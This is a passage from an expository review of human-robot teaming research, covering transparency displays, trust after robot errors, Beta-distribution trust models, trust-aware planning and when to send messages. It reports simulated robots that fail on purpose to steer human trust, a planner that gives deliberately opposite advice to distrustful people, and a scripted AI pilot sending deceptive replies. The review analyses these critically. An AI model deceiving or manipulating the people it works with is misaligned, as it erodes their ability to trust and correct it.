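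The students' comments suggest a problem that did not show up in the workload scores. Of the 15 students with the fullest display, 12 named the basic status icon as useful, three named the zones, and nobody named the forecast or the uncertainty markings. With the second version, 11 of 15 had named the zones, so the additions seem to have made students pay less attention to the reasons. Boyce and colleagues suggest that the forecast icon looked too much like the status icon, so the problem may be the icon's design rather than the amount of information. They treat the experiment as a pilot study.

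*Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* reports a contrasting result from an experiment with four versions of the display. Participants trusted the ASM most and kept track of the situation best when the display gave predictions as well as plans and reasons. Barnes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from research on three simulated military tasks: supporting infantry, defending a perimeter and planning a convoy's route. More transparency improved performance and helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones, while trust stayed the same or rose.

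*Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which people rated a robot as more trustworthy when it also gave its predictions and uncertainty, although it was no more reliable. The higher rating was an improvement only if people had trusted the robot too little at first, and a trust score alone cannot show whether they had.

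### Trust after the robot makes a mistake

In the third and last study in the ASM project, the robot was sometimes wrong. Most research on transparency had used machines that never made mistakes, according to the Army Research Laboratory article that announced the study, *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019). *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) is the formal account of the study.

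The researchers varied the robot's transparency and reliability, and each participant experienced the different conditions. Participants watched a simulated squad and its robot cross a training course, and they also looked out for targets. The simulated soldiers always responded correctly to events on the course, but the robot occasionally misunderstood a situation and did the wrong thing.

After participants saw the robot make an error, they rated its future reliability lower, even if it made no more errors, and those ratings recovered slowly. They stayed less confident in their ratings for the rest of the trials than people who had never seen an error. They also trusted the robot less and rated it as less likeable, intelligent and safe. Showing the robot's reasoning did not prevent this.

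Every version of the robot in the experiment reported its actions, the reasons for them and the outcome it expected. The more transparent version also explained the logic behind those reasons. This extra explanation did little to protect trust, but the experiment did not test how trust would change if the robot gave no reasons at all.

The lasting drop does not prove that people overreacted, either. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a robot and estimates its reliability by Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

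- After ten correct actions: 11 ÷ 12 = 92 per cent
- After nine correct actions and one error: 10 ÷ 12 = 83 per cent
- After ten more correct actions, with no error on record: 21 ÷ 22 = 95 per cent
- After ten more correct actions, with one error on record: 20 ÷ 22 = 91 per cent

After ten perfect actions in a row, the observer who saw the error still has a lower estimate of the robot's reliability. That estimate is also less certain, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 6 percentage points instead of 4. Sound reasoning from the robot's record would produce both the slow recovery and the lower confidence. To show that people overreact to an error, researchers would have to compare people's ratings with the robot's true error rate.

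An explanation could justify a faster recovery of trust if it showed that the error was unlikely to happen again. The robot's reasoning at the time of the error may not show that. If a robot mistakes a shadow for a ditch, its display can read "Ditch ahead, turning left", which accurately explains the turn but not why the robot mistook the shadow for a ditch. In the earlier experiment on automated aids, the explanations that helped people explained why the aid made errors, which is more useful for predicting the next one.

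More transparency raised trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information, but not in its other functions. Julia Wright, who led the study, thought that detailed information might offset some of the effects of unreliability in particular tasks. Wright and colleagues found no increase in workload and no decline in how well participants spotted targets. They also found no gain in situation awareness, which is disappointing for a model built to support it.

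These experiments varied what the display showed but not how late the information arrived. Barnes and colleagues add that the research measured static decisions, in which each trial showed a single moment and did not depend on the one before. In the field, a late message would affect the three levels differently. If the report in the table arrived a minute late from a robot moving at one metre per second, the robot would be 60 metres further along the track than the soldier would assume. The reason would probably still hold, because mortar fire makes the west track dangerous for longer than a minute. The prediction would still be usable if the message carried the time it was sent, since 12 minutes to the gate would become 11. If the link then failed, the prediction would also let the soldier judge when the robot was overdue. The prediction takes the longest to read, but it may therefore be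 the most useful level on a bad link, although the robot still has to weigh each message against the soldier's attention it takes up.

### Who has the last word

The ASM's display sent information in one direction. In a 2022 experiment, Wright and colleagues studied what happens when the person can reply. The 32 participants, aged 18 to 26, worked with a simulated robot on a cordon-and-search task. The robot searched a building while the participant watched the road outside and reported people, suspicious vehicles and obstacles. When somebody entered the area, the robot asked in writing whether it had correctly judged who the person was and what they were doing. The participant confirmed the robot's assessment or chose a correction.

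For the 15 participants in the directive style, the exchange ended there. For the 17 in the non-directive style, the robot then reviewed the answer and said whether it agreed. Each participant did the task once in light traffic, with something new appearing about every ten seconds, and once in heavy traffic, with something new about every five.

Traffic affected performance more than style did. In heavy traffic, the rate at which participants wrongly reported obstacles rose from 0.10 to 0.40 in the non-directive group and from 0.08 to 0.37 in the directive group. Neither traffic nor style changed how often people answered the robot's questions correctly.

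The robot's communication style mattered mainly when participants were busy. In light traffic, both groups took about four seconds to identify a dangerous (armed) person. In heavy traffic, the directive group still took 4.0 seconds, but the non-directive group took 6.0. People crossed the area in about ten seconds, so the extra two seconds were a fifth of the time available. When the task was to identify people in general, the non-directive group was slower in light traffic too, at 4.3 seconds against 3.5. In heavy traffic, the directive group identified 77 per cent of people correctly. The non-directive group identified fewer, but the study gives its figure as 60 per cent in one passage and 49 per cent in another.

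The experiment had too few participants to reliably detect differences in these identification tasks, so Wright and colleagues relied on effect sizes instead of statistical significance. The two-second gap was significant by the usual standard, but the researchers made dozens of comparisons, and some would meet that standard by chance. The result needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to design a robot.

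The main difference between the styles was an extra message, though their names suggest a difference in tone. The non-directive robot gave people feedback, had the last word and gave them one more thing to read, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these. The extra reading is the simplest explanation for the slower responses, since it would take people's eyes off the road in any traffic and slow them most when there was most to watch. A polite acknowledgement may therefore seriously delay a warning on a busy road, even if it does little harm on a quiet one.

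Neither style nor traffic affected trust. Wright and colleagues had expected people to trust the robot much less if it could contradict them. But the exchanges had no effect on how the simulation turned out, so a robot that wrongly disagreed did not harm the mission. People might react differently to a robot that acted on its own view after they had corrected it.

The workload results cast doubt on the questionnaires in the earlier studies. Overall questionnaire scores were nearly the same for both styles, and the directive group reported more physical demand. But eye-tracking cameras recorded longer blinks in the non-directive group, which the researchers interpreted as greater mental workload. They suggest that the robot's feedback made people feel more competent, so the extra work did not feel harder. If so, the ASM displays could have added to workload without changing what students reported.

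### Sending information before anyone asks

Members of a good human team often anticipate what information a colleague will need and send it without being asked. Researchers call this anticipatory pushing. *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021), a study funded by the US Navy's research office, examined whether anticipatory pushing is associated with trust when one teammate is a machine. Sixty people worked in 30 teams to fly a simulated drone and photograph targets. In each team, one participant navigated and the other took the photographs. The pilot was supposedly an AI, but a trained experimenter in another room played the part from a script. All three communicated by text chat.

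Each team flew five missions in a session of about seven hours. The first mission was routine, and the researchers introduced failures in the other four. Some failures affected the equipment, such as missing flight data or a one-way break in communication between the photographer and the pilot. Others affected the supposed AI, which stopped responding properly to messages. In one failure, it flew the drone to an enemy waypoint while sending deceptive replies. Participants rated their trust in each teammate after the first and fifth missions.

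Bhatti and colleagues conclude that, under degraded conditions, pushing and trust rose between the two humans and fell between the humans and the AI. Their detailed results support only part of this. Pushing rose significantly from each human to the other and from the navigator to the AI. The only exception was pushing from the photographer to the AI, where the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060). The navigator pushed more information to the AI than anyone pushed to anyone else. Trust in the AI did fall, but the findings on trust between the humans are inconsistent. Bhatti and colleagues report a general rise, but also that the navigator trusted the photographer less under degraded conditions.

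One explanation for the fall in trust is that people judge machines more harshly than they judge other people. The experiment cannot test this, because the script made only the AI fail. A pilot who flies to an enemy waypoint and lies about it should lose the team's trust, whether human or not. In a fair test, the scripted pilot would make the same errors with every team, but half of the teams would believe the pilot was a person.

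The AI's silence may also have lowered trust. The researchers defined trust as the expectation that teammates will share what others need, and by that definition the AI was a poor teammate because its script never let it send information without being asked. But it was just as silent in the first mission, so silence alone does not explain why trust fell later. The silence may have mattered more once things went wrong and the humans needed warnings.

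The order of the missions also complicates the comparison, because every team flew the routine mission first and the degraded ones afterwards. By the second questionnaire, the two humans had worked together for hours, which could have changed their trust even without any failures. A group that flew five routine missions would have shown how much of the change came from time spent together.

Need seems to explain the increase in messages to the AI better than trust does. The pilot needed information from both humans to do the job, and the navigator was often the only one who had it. Bhatti and colleagues acknowledge that some of the pushing may have been a reaction to poor performance rather than anticipation. People may also have repeated themselves because the scripted AI ignored misspelt and unclear messages. The researchers suggest that pushing might serve as a measure of trust, but in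 their data the navigator sent the AI more information while trust in it was falling, so a robot that estimated trust by counting its teammates' messages would have been wrong.

The effect of a degraded link is equally hard to isolate, because the analysis combined all six types of failure. The break in communication may help explain why the increase in the photographer's messages to the pilot was less clear than the other increases. But the analysis does not show how trust changes when only the link fails and the machine still works perfectly.

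### Speech and lights in an emergency room

The effect of a robot's message depends partly on which sense it uses, because a soldier's eyes are often busy. Evidence from a busy team comes from medicine. *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025) tested a robotic crash cart, a trolley of emergency supplies that helps staff find items. The 115 participants were healthcare workers at a two-day training event. In groups of nine or ten, they spent 15 minutes trying to resuscitate a mannequin of a 12-month-old boy while actors playing relatives cried, shouted and interrupted them.

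Some groups had a cart that said where an item was, such as "Drawer 1". Others had a cart that lit up the correct drawer, and the rest had an ordinary cart. Two physician assistants secretly operated the robotic carts, so the experiment tested ways of communicating and not the carts' ability to understand people.

Participants with the speaking cart reported less effort than those with lights or an ordinary cart, and less mental demand than those with lights. These results come from only 45 workload questionnaires (19 for speech, 11 for lights and 15 for the ordinary cart), and the combined test of all the workload measures was not significant (p = 0.086). People in the same group went through the same emergency, so their answers were not fully independent. Attitudes to working with robots were similar for speech and lights. The study did not measure whether either helped staff find supplies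 faster.

The advantage of speech makes sense for somebody who is looking at a patient or a doorway. The spoken message was also very short and answered a question the person had just asked. A spoken version of the 45-word report in the table would compete with the squad's own voices, and playing it over a loudspeaker could give away the squad's position. Speech may suit the urgent part of Level 1, with the reasons and predictions on a display for the soldier to read when there is time.

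The cart also had no message for when staff asked for an item it did not hold. Tanjim and colleagues think this may have contributed to frustration, which was slightly but not significantly higher with the robotic carts. One operator asked for a button to make the cart announce that an item was missing. Without such a message, staff could not tell whether the cart lacked the item or had not registered the request, much as a squad leader cannot tell whether a robot is idle or jammed.

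### From students to soldiers

The results that depend on ordinary limits of attention are the most likely to apply to soldiers. Soldiers also need time to read, and an extra message will take their eyes off the road too. The distraction may be worse for them than for students at a desk, because they are also carrying a rifle, listening to a radio or watching for an ambush. Training could reduce it by making the icons familiar. The students in Boyce and colleagues' experiment had about 45 minutes to learn the display, whereas a squad could practise for months.

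Trust ratings are harder to transfer to soldiers. By Lee and See's definition, trust requires that the person is vulnerable to what the machine does. The students who watched the ASM cross a map risked nothing if it took the wrong path, and they could not intervene. Their ratings are closer to an opinion of the robot than to a decision to follow it. Soldiers would probably also trust a robot less after an error, but the size and duration of the drop could differ. A squad might stop using a robot after an error that nearly killed somebody, while an error that a soldier recognised from training might hardly affect trust.

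Orders and doctrine also shape what soldiers do. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and a better display would have had to counteract that training. The experiments gave students no comparable reason to accept or reject a robot's advice. An experiment with soldiers would need to give them the kind of training their unit gives, then measure whether they follow, check or override the robot when it is right and when it is wrong.

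Experience may make a difference even among soldiers. In interviews about the ASM, 11 of 12 junior soldiers thought such a robot was a good idea. Six soldiers of higher rank, most of whom had worked with robots on deployment, were less positive and doubted it would help unless one soldier gave up other duties to control it. Soldiers of their rank would lead the squads and train the people who used the robot.

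## How a robot estimates its teammate's trust and decides when to send a message

The junior soldiers who liked the idea of the Autonomous Squad Member might act on a poor report from it, and the higher-ranking soldiers who doubted it might ignore a sound one. A robot that estimated each person's trust could adjust what it attempts first and what it sends. People won't answer an 11-question trust scale while searching a building, so researchers have tried to calculate trust from data the robot can record itself. They use similar calculations to decide whether a message is worth the person's attention.

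### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a tally of good and bad experience. One number, α (alpha), stands for the person's positive experience with the robot, and another, β (beta), for the negative. Trust runs from 0 to 1 and follows a Beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends only on α and β. The best single estimate is the mean of that curve:

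expected trust = α ÷ (α + β)

When the robot succeeds at a task, the model adds a success weight to α. When the robot fails, the model adds a failure weight to β. The starting values describe the person's attitude before the first task. Suppose a squad leader starts with α = 8 and β = 2, a success adds 1 and a failure adds 3 (all invented values):

- At the start: 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80
- After one success: 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82
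- After one failure instead: 8 ÷ 13 = 0.62
- After that failure and twelve successes: 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80

The robot needs twelve successful tasks to make up for one failure. Laplace's rule of succession, used in the last section to estimate reliability, is the special case in which α and β both start at 1 and both weights are 1. Unequal weights let the model describe people whose trust responds more strongly to failure than that rule predicts, which Guo and Yang found was true of most of their participants.

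The model also makes trust settle with experience, as earlier experiments had found. A squad leader with α = 80 and β = 20 has the same trust of 0.80, but a failure lowers it only to 0.78. If the robot's reliability stays constant at r, trust eventually settles at:

r × success weight ÷ (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

With the weights above, a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time ends up with trust of 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. To hold trust at 0.80, it would have to succeed 92 per cent of the time. The gap between 0.90 and 0.75 does not prove that the person trusts the robot too little, because a trust rating is not a forecast of how often the robot will succeed. The person may also have good reason to weigh failures more heavily if missing a gunman does far more harm than a correct search does good.

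### Testing the tally on drone operators

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment, in which 39 people each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. Participants had to steer with a joystick and check the drones' images for threats, but could see the display for only one task at a time. The drones raised an alert when they detected a threat, and were 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. Participants rated their trust after every trial.

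The researchers then predicted each person's ratings from only some of them. They learned what starting values and weights people tend to have from the other 38 participants, fitted these to the person's first ten ratings, and adjusted the fit at every tenth rating after that. The estimator therefore still needs about a fifth of the questionnaires. Between ratings, it relies on the drones' record of successes and failures.

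Guo and Yang's model had a typical error (root mean square error) of 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's 1992 time-series model and 0.139 for Xu and Dudek's 2015 model, Optimo. Both older models adjust their trust estimates in linear steps, so they miss the way trust settles and can predict values outside the scale. But the comparison put Optimo at a disadvantage, because it normally also uses the person's behaviour, such as taking over from the robot. Guo and Yang removed that input so that all three models used only the performance record.

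In the squad leader's case, trust fell by 0.18 after a failure and rose by 0.02 after a success. With an error of 0.07, a robot using this estimator could probably tell that trust had fallen, but not whether three or five successes had followed. Asking for ratings less often made the estimate only moderately worse, increasing the error from 0.059 with a rating every second trial to 0.085 with one every 25th.

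The average also hides differences between people. Most participants, whom Guo and Yang call Bayesian decision makers, had trust that followed the model. In a second group, the oscillators, trust swung widely. The third group, the disbelievers, trusted the drones very little throughout, and four participants gave very low ratings almost regardless of what the drones did. A robot that relied only on its own good record would badly overestimate a disbeliever's trust. It would need a few real ratings from each teammate to tell which group they belonged to.

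### Planning around a person's trust

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Min Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) builds an estimate of trust into a robot's planning. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a method of planning when some relevant information is hidden. Here the hidden variable is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the robot assigns a probability to each level. High trust becomes more probable if the person lets the robot handle something fragile, and less probable if the person steps in. The model also predicts how each success or failure will change trust. The robot then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, so it may do something of little immediate value to raise trust for later.

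The task was to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or take the object themselves. The table lists the team's points for each outcome. Its last row, calculated from them, gives the probability of success above which letting the robot continue earns more points on average than taking the object.

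| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Letting the robot continue pays if its chance of success is | above zero | above 67 per cent | above 75 per cent |

A person with little trust in the robot can safely let it take a bottle but should stop it from taking the glass, so the trust-planning robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. The robot it competed against ignored trust and started with the glass, which was worth the most points.

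Chen and colleagues compared the two in an online experiment, where 201 people watched videos of the robot, and in a laboratory experiment, where 20 people worked with a real one. The robot never failed in either experiment, so people never needed to step in. Online, people working with the trust-planning robot stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass. In the laboratory, they never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71 per cent less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-planning robot scored significantly more points in both experiments.

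Average trust hardly differed between the two robots. The gain came from the order of the tasks, since the trust-planning robot reached for the glass after people had seen it succeed. A fixed rule of starting with the objects safest to drop would have produced much the same order without any estimate of trust. The evidence that trust improved the predictions of people's behaviour is thin. A model that included trust fitted the training data only slightly better than one without it (a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4), even though it had more parameters. Estimating trust should matter more when people differ and the robot has to choose a different order for each.

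### A robot that manages trust

Chen and colleagues then calculated what the robot should do if it would drop the glass nine times out of ten. The team then does better if the person takes the glass, so the danger is that the person trusts the robot too much. They allowed the robot to fail on purpose and lowered the value of a bottle to 0.3 points, so that failing with one would lose few points. The best plan began with the can, to see whether the person would step in. If the person did not, the robot took this as a sign of high trust and deliberately failed with the bottles, to make the person more likely to take over at the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan that kept trust as high as possible. Chen and colleagues computed these results from their model and did not test deliberate failure with people.

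The result supports the case for calibrated rather than maximum trust, but the method gives the person roughly the right level of trust for a false reason. Someone who discovered the deception would have grounds to doubt every later success and failure, and the model cannot represent that loss of trust because it assumes people do not expect the robot to deceive them. The staged failures also lower trust in the robot with bottles, which it handles well. Chen and colleagues chose to stage failures partly because their robot arm could not speak. A robot with even a narrow radio link could send "I will probably drop the glass", which would lower trust only for the task where it should be low.

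Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, show how a robot's plan can become manipulative without anyone designing it to. In their simulation, a robot scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before going in. They compared two assumptions about how people with low trust respond to this advice. Under the "disuse" model, they ignore it and decide for themselves, while under the "reverse psychology" model, they tend to do the opposite.

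Under the reverse-psychology model, the robot expected distrustful people to do the opposite of what it recommended. When it planned only for speed and safety, it therefore recommended the opposite of what it wanted them to do. It also had an incentive to lower their trust further, because a person who reliably does the opposite is as easy to steer as one who reliably obeys. This behaviour disappeared under the disuse model, so it depended on both the reverse-psychology model and a goal that gave trust no value of its own. If the reverse-psychology model is wrong, a sceptical soldier whom the robot tells to leave protective gear off at a dangerous site may follow the advice.

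Guo and colleagues corrected most of the manipulation by adding a reward for gaining trust, which was largest at the early sites. The reward barely lowered the mission score when trust started high. When trust started low and people did the opposite of what the robot advised, the average score worsened from −768 to −833. But when the robot expected people to do the opposite and they just ignored it, the reward improved the score from −809 to −763. A robot with the correct model of those people scored −711. The correction also failed when the robot had only one interaction left, because there was no later trust to gain. For a robot that meets a soldier only once, a firm ban on false advice would therefore work better than a reward.

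Earning trust and performing well need not conflict. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) had the person and the robot calibrate their beliefs about each other's intentions and capabilities, and found in experiments that both trust and team performance rose. For a robot with a radio, the honest way to change someone's trust is to send them accurate information about what it can do. The robot then has to decide when that information is worth sending.

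### When a message is worth sending

A robot should send a message when the expected improvement in its teammate's decision outweighs the airtime and attention the message takes. Suppose the robot finds rubble blocking the east street, and the squad is about to choose between the east street and the west. A wrong turn delays the squad by 20 minutes. A squad leader who does not know about the rubble takes the east street half the time, so without the message the squad loses 0.5 × 20 = 10 minutes on average. The message takes five seconds to read but delays the squad by 2 minutes, because they may have to stop behind cover before anyone can look at a handset.

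- If the squad leader surely does not know, the message saves 10 minutes and costs 2, so the robot should send it.
- If the squad leader already knows with probability 0.9, the message saves 0.1 × 10 = 1 minute on average and still costs 2, so the robot should stay silent.

The two sides are equal when the probability that the leader knows is 0.8. If the message took only 12 seconds, they would be equal at 0.98. The robot could then send almost everything and would hardly need a model of the leader, so estimating what people know matters most when messages take a long time.

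*Where Do You Mean?* (2026), a paper on cooperating robots, puts the gain into a formula. If b is the recipient's belief before the message, b′ the belief after it, and Q the expected value to the team of an action a, then:

gain = (highest Q for any a, given b′) − (highest Q for any a, given b)

The gain from a message depends on the recipient's job. An object's position relative to a landmark may help the robot that has to pick up the object but be useless to the one carrying the basket, which may need to know whether the route is clear.

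Taken literally, though, the formula undervalues bad news. A squad leader who thinks both streets are open expects no delay. After hearing about the rubble, the leader takes the west street and still expects no delay, so the formula gives a gain of zero, even though the message saves ten minutes on average. The sender has to use its own knowledge of the street to score both the choice the leader would make without the message and the choice the leader would make with it. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2026) defines one of its measures of value this way.

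Rezazadeh and colleagues also worked out the cost side for a fading radio link. They proved that, under their scheduling rule, an agent sends a message only if:

value > price of airtime × (airtime per attempt ÷ chance of delivery)

A message that gets through one time in four thus takes, on average, four times as much airtime to deliver as one that always arrives. The rule also determines the transmission rate. The robot sends a message that barely justifies its airtime at the rate that uses the least airtime per delivery, and sends a much more valuable one at a slower rate that is more likely to get through on a weak signal.

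They tested the rule in simulated searches of a disaster area, mostly with six agents and eight survivors. It met the same mission targets as the best of 38 schedules that sent updates at regular intervals, while using the radio channel from the agents to their coordinator 1.2 to 8.5 times less. The largest reduction came in the rescue task with the weakest signal. Part of the efficiency came from compact messages. Confirming a survivor's position took 18 bits, compared with about 1,480 for a status report in English.

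The saving survived even when estimates of a message's value were typically wrong by a factor of seven, because an error changes the decision only when the value is already close to the threshold for sending the message. More surprisingly, a measure that predicted what each teammate would do with the message had no consistent advantage over simpler measures, such as the amount or age of the information it contained. This is only weak evidence against modelling teammates, because the simulations made it easy to track what each teammate knew. A coordinator kept broadcasting what the team had established, and an agent that received a fact knew it from then on. Rezazadeh and colleagues did not have to allow for a soldier who has not read a message that reached their handset.

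Their penalty for sending a message also did not account for attention. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the effect of interruptions on 30 participants, who memorised ten words and walked to a workstation while a robot fetched the pen they would need there. In all but the first trial, the robot interrupted to ask where they were going. The interruptions barely affected memory, with participants recalling 75 per cent of the words without a question and between 75 and 76 per cent with one, depending on when, where and how the robot asked. But they rated the robot as less helpful when it asked, usually by less than one point out of five.

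That effect is small, but the conditions were undemanding. The exchange lasted about five seconds, and looking away had no consequences. In Wright and colleagues' cordon-and-search experiment, an extra message was associated with a two-second delay in spotting armed people, but only in heavy traffic. Treating every message as a fixed loss of 2 minutes or 5 seconds is therefore too simple, and the robot would need to estimate how busy the person is. The lower helpfulness ratings suggest that messages could also do harm over time, if people come to ignore a robot that interrupts them too often. Mannem and colleagues always ran the question-free trial first, so some of the difference may reflect fatigue or boredom.

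When a robot can describe only part of its plan, it should start with the part its teammate would find hardest to guess. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) has the robot estimate what the person expects it to do, then report the action that best separates its real plan from the alternatives. This was usually an action near the end of the plan, because a person can work out much more of the robot's route from where it will leave the building than from its next turn. A user study found these messages informative for people as well. For the squad, "Leaving by north gate" would be a better use of one line than "Turning left".

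### How a wrong model leads to a wrong silence

The blocked-route calculation depends on the robot's estimate of whether the squad leader knows about the rubble. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make such estimates by watching people. The robot keeps two maps, one of where it believes objects are and one of where it thinks the person believes they are. When it sees the person, it uses their hips and shoulders to work out which way they are facing. It then assumes they have seen every object in their view that no wall hides, and updates the second map. If it loses sight of them, it guesses the path they took and fills in what they would have seen on the way.

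Kolb and colleagues tested this in a simulated house whose owner comes home to find most things moved. The robot's estimate of where the owner believed each object to be was off by about 0.36 metres on average. But the owner was a simulated character with perfect perception, so the test shows that the robot could reconstruct what was visible, not what a real person would have noticed. Kolb and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest replacing "seen" with a probability.

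A soldier can miss rubble in a side street by looking at a window on the other side while walking past, or by looking straight at the rubble through smoke. In either case, a robot using this method would record that the soldier knows about the rubble. Suppose it sets the probability at 0.9 when the soldier has noticed nothing. The robot then values a message at 1 minute when the true value is 10, so it stays silent to save the 2 minutes that sending would take, and the squad loses 10 minutes on average. The tolerance for rough estimates in the radio simulations gives no protection here, because the estimated value is below 2 minutes and the true value is above it.

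The robot may also fail to learn from the mistake. A soldier who doesn't know about the rubble will still take the west street half the time by chance. If the robot sees the squad turn west, and assumes that informed people always do, its estimate of the probability that the soldier knows rises from 0.9 to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95, even though the soldier doesn't know. The soldier is unlikely to correct the robot, because nobody asks about an obstacle they have no reason to suspect. An unnecessary message, by contrast, soon draws a complaint, so a robot that learns only from complaints will gradually come to send too few messages.

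Kolb and colleagues' final demonstration involves the same trade-off. The robot used a language model to choose which misplaced objects to mention for a given activity, such as cooking. With one set of instructions, 77 per cent of the objects it mentioned were relevant, but it mentioned only 41 per cent of the relevant objects. With another, it mentioned 86 per cent of the relevant objects, but only 56 per cent of its mentions were relevant. Kolb and colleagues prefer the first, since people at home would rather have fewer suggestions than wrong ones. The second suits the blocked-route example better, because the penalty there for missing a useful message is five times the penalty for sending a message, so the robot should speak whenever there is more than a one-in-five chance that the squad leader doesn't know.

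Asking the squad leader would not help much in this case, because the question "Do you know the east street is blocked?" already contains the message. A better safeguard is for the robot to always send facts whose omission could cause serious harm, whatever it estimates, and to apply the calculation to the rest.

### Hearing mental models drift apart

A robot that can hear its team has another source of evidence. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, studied how to detect differences between teammates' mental models from what they say. They sort these differences into four types:

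- A **belief contradiction** occurs when one person believes something and another believes the opposite.
- An **omission** occurs when something one person knows is missing from another's model.
- A **false belief** conflicts with established facts.
- An **unsupported belief** has nothing to confirm or contradict it.

Twenty pairs of people played a video game in which one person read descriptions of targets and the other used binoculars to find and photograph them. Each pair played four eight-minute levels, talking over an audio channel. A language model used the transcripts to update a record of each person's beliefs, goals and commitments, and flagged the discrepancies. It found 1,447, or about 72 per pair and more than two a minute. Most were omissions, and false or unsupported beliefs were rare.

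Kowalyshyn and Scheutz then predicted each pair's total in the fourth level by averaging its totals from the first three levels. The predictions correlated with the actual totals at 0.56. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz warn that this may only be because some pairs have more discrepancies than others throughout, not because one discrepancy leads to another. As a check on the method, they compared two pairs. The pair with more discrepancies scored 5 points out of 19, and the other scored 8. Two pairs are too few to show that the discrepancies caused the lower score.

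Omissions are the most common kind of mismatch, and a robot can fix them by sending a message. But a robot that reported every omission would interrupt the team twice a minute, and many of the omissions would not matter. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz note that a team can tolerate omissions if its members can get the information when they need it. When the robot detects an omission, it therefore has to apply the message rule and check whether the missing fact would change a decision.

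This method infers what a teammate doesn't know by comparing what their role requires them to know with what their words reveal, so it can wrongly conclude that a quiet teammate lacks information. Kolb and colleagues' robot, which watches where people look, makes the opposite mistake when it treats everything in view as known. Combining the two methods would help, provided the robot can hear the team properly. If the link is broken, words may be missing only because the radio failed.

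### Repairing trust or settling for enough

A robot will eventually make a mistake that people notice, and it can then try to repair their trust with an apology, denial, explanation or promise. Studies of these methods have had mixed results, and no method has proved best overall. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, report that apologies work better soon after the failure and that explanations work less well when the failure is severe. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, cites an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the four methods fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three violations.

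Webb and Hunt argue that the main goal should be "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for what the team has to do next, rather than trust repair, because the trust a team needs changes with the task. The robot or its teammates can try to raise trust when it is too low, or lower it when it is too high for what the robot can do, for instance by warning of a limitation. They can also reduce the trust the task requires by giving a person more control.

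After one failure, the squad leader's trust is 0.62. Suppose that sending the robot to search alone requires trust of 0.80, and that searching with a person checking each room by camera requires 0.60. A team that aims to repair trust needs twelve successes before the robot can work alone again, while one that aims only for enough trust to continue can use the camera check at once. Each checked room also gives the leader new evidence. But the check needs pictures, and each one takes 80 seconds to send over the 10-kilobit link.

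A leader can trust a robot enough for the task but more than it deserves. If the robot finds people only 60 per cent of the time, raising the leader's trust to 0.80 would meet the requirement but endanger the squad. The system needs an independent estimate of what the robot can do, and it should raise trust only to the level that estimate supports. In Kalluri's simulated teams, the scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust, 73 out of 100, although only a third of its tasks succeeded. Kalluri attributes a related result to repair mechanisms that stayed active after failures. The simulation matched published findings for only four of eight influences on trust, but it illustrates how a system that measured only trust would miss the robot's poor performance.

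Webb and Hunt want each robot to keep two estimates, one of how much others trust it and one of how much it can rely on them. The estimates would draw on several signals, because no single one is dependable. Movement is one possible signal. In an experiment where 22 people each worked with two wheeled robots in a space of about 200 square metres, changes in trust correlated with how closely the person moved in step with the robot they used most. The researchers had deliberately interrupted communications, which complicates the signal because a robot that has stopped responding cannot move in step with a person, however much that person trusts it. Webb and Hunt present the system as an outline, and nobody has yet shown that it keeps a team's trust at the right level during a mission.

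### Results the person never sees

The Beta model updates trust after each of the robot's successes and failures, so it assumes that the person sees the results at once. That was true in the drone experiment, and Guo and Yang list delayed results as a problem for later work. In a building, the squad leader may see very few. Suppose the leader again starts with α = 8 and β = 2, and the robot searches ten rooms, eight correctly and two wrongly:

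| What the leader sees | The leader's trust | The robot's estimate from its own log |
|---|---|---|
| All ten results | 16 ÷ 24 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Only the eight successes | 16 ÷ 18 = 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Only the two failures | 8 ÷ 16 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Nothing | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 | 0.67 |

The second row is the most dangerous. The leader's trust has risen while the robot's estimate of it has fallen, so a robot that tried to correct the supposed lack of trust would push the leader's trust further in the wrong direction. The situation in the third row is likely when a robot works unnoticed until it gets stuck and somebody has to fetch it.

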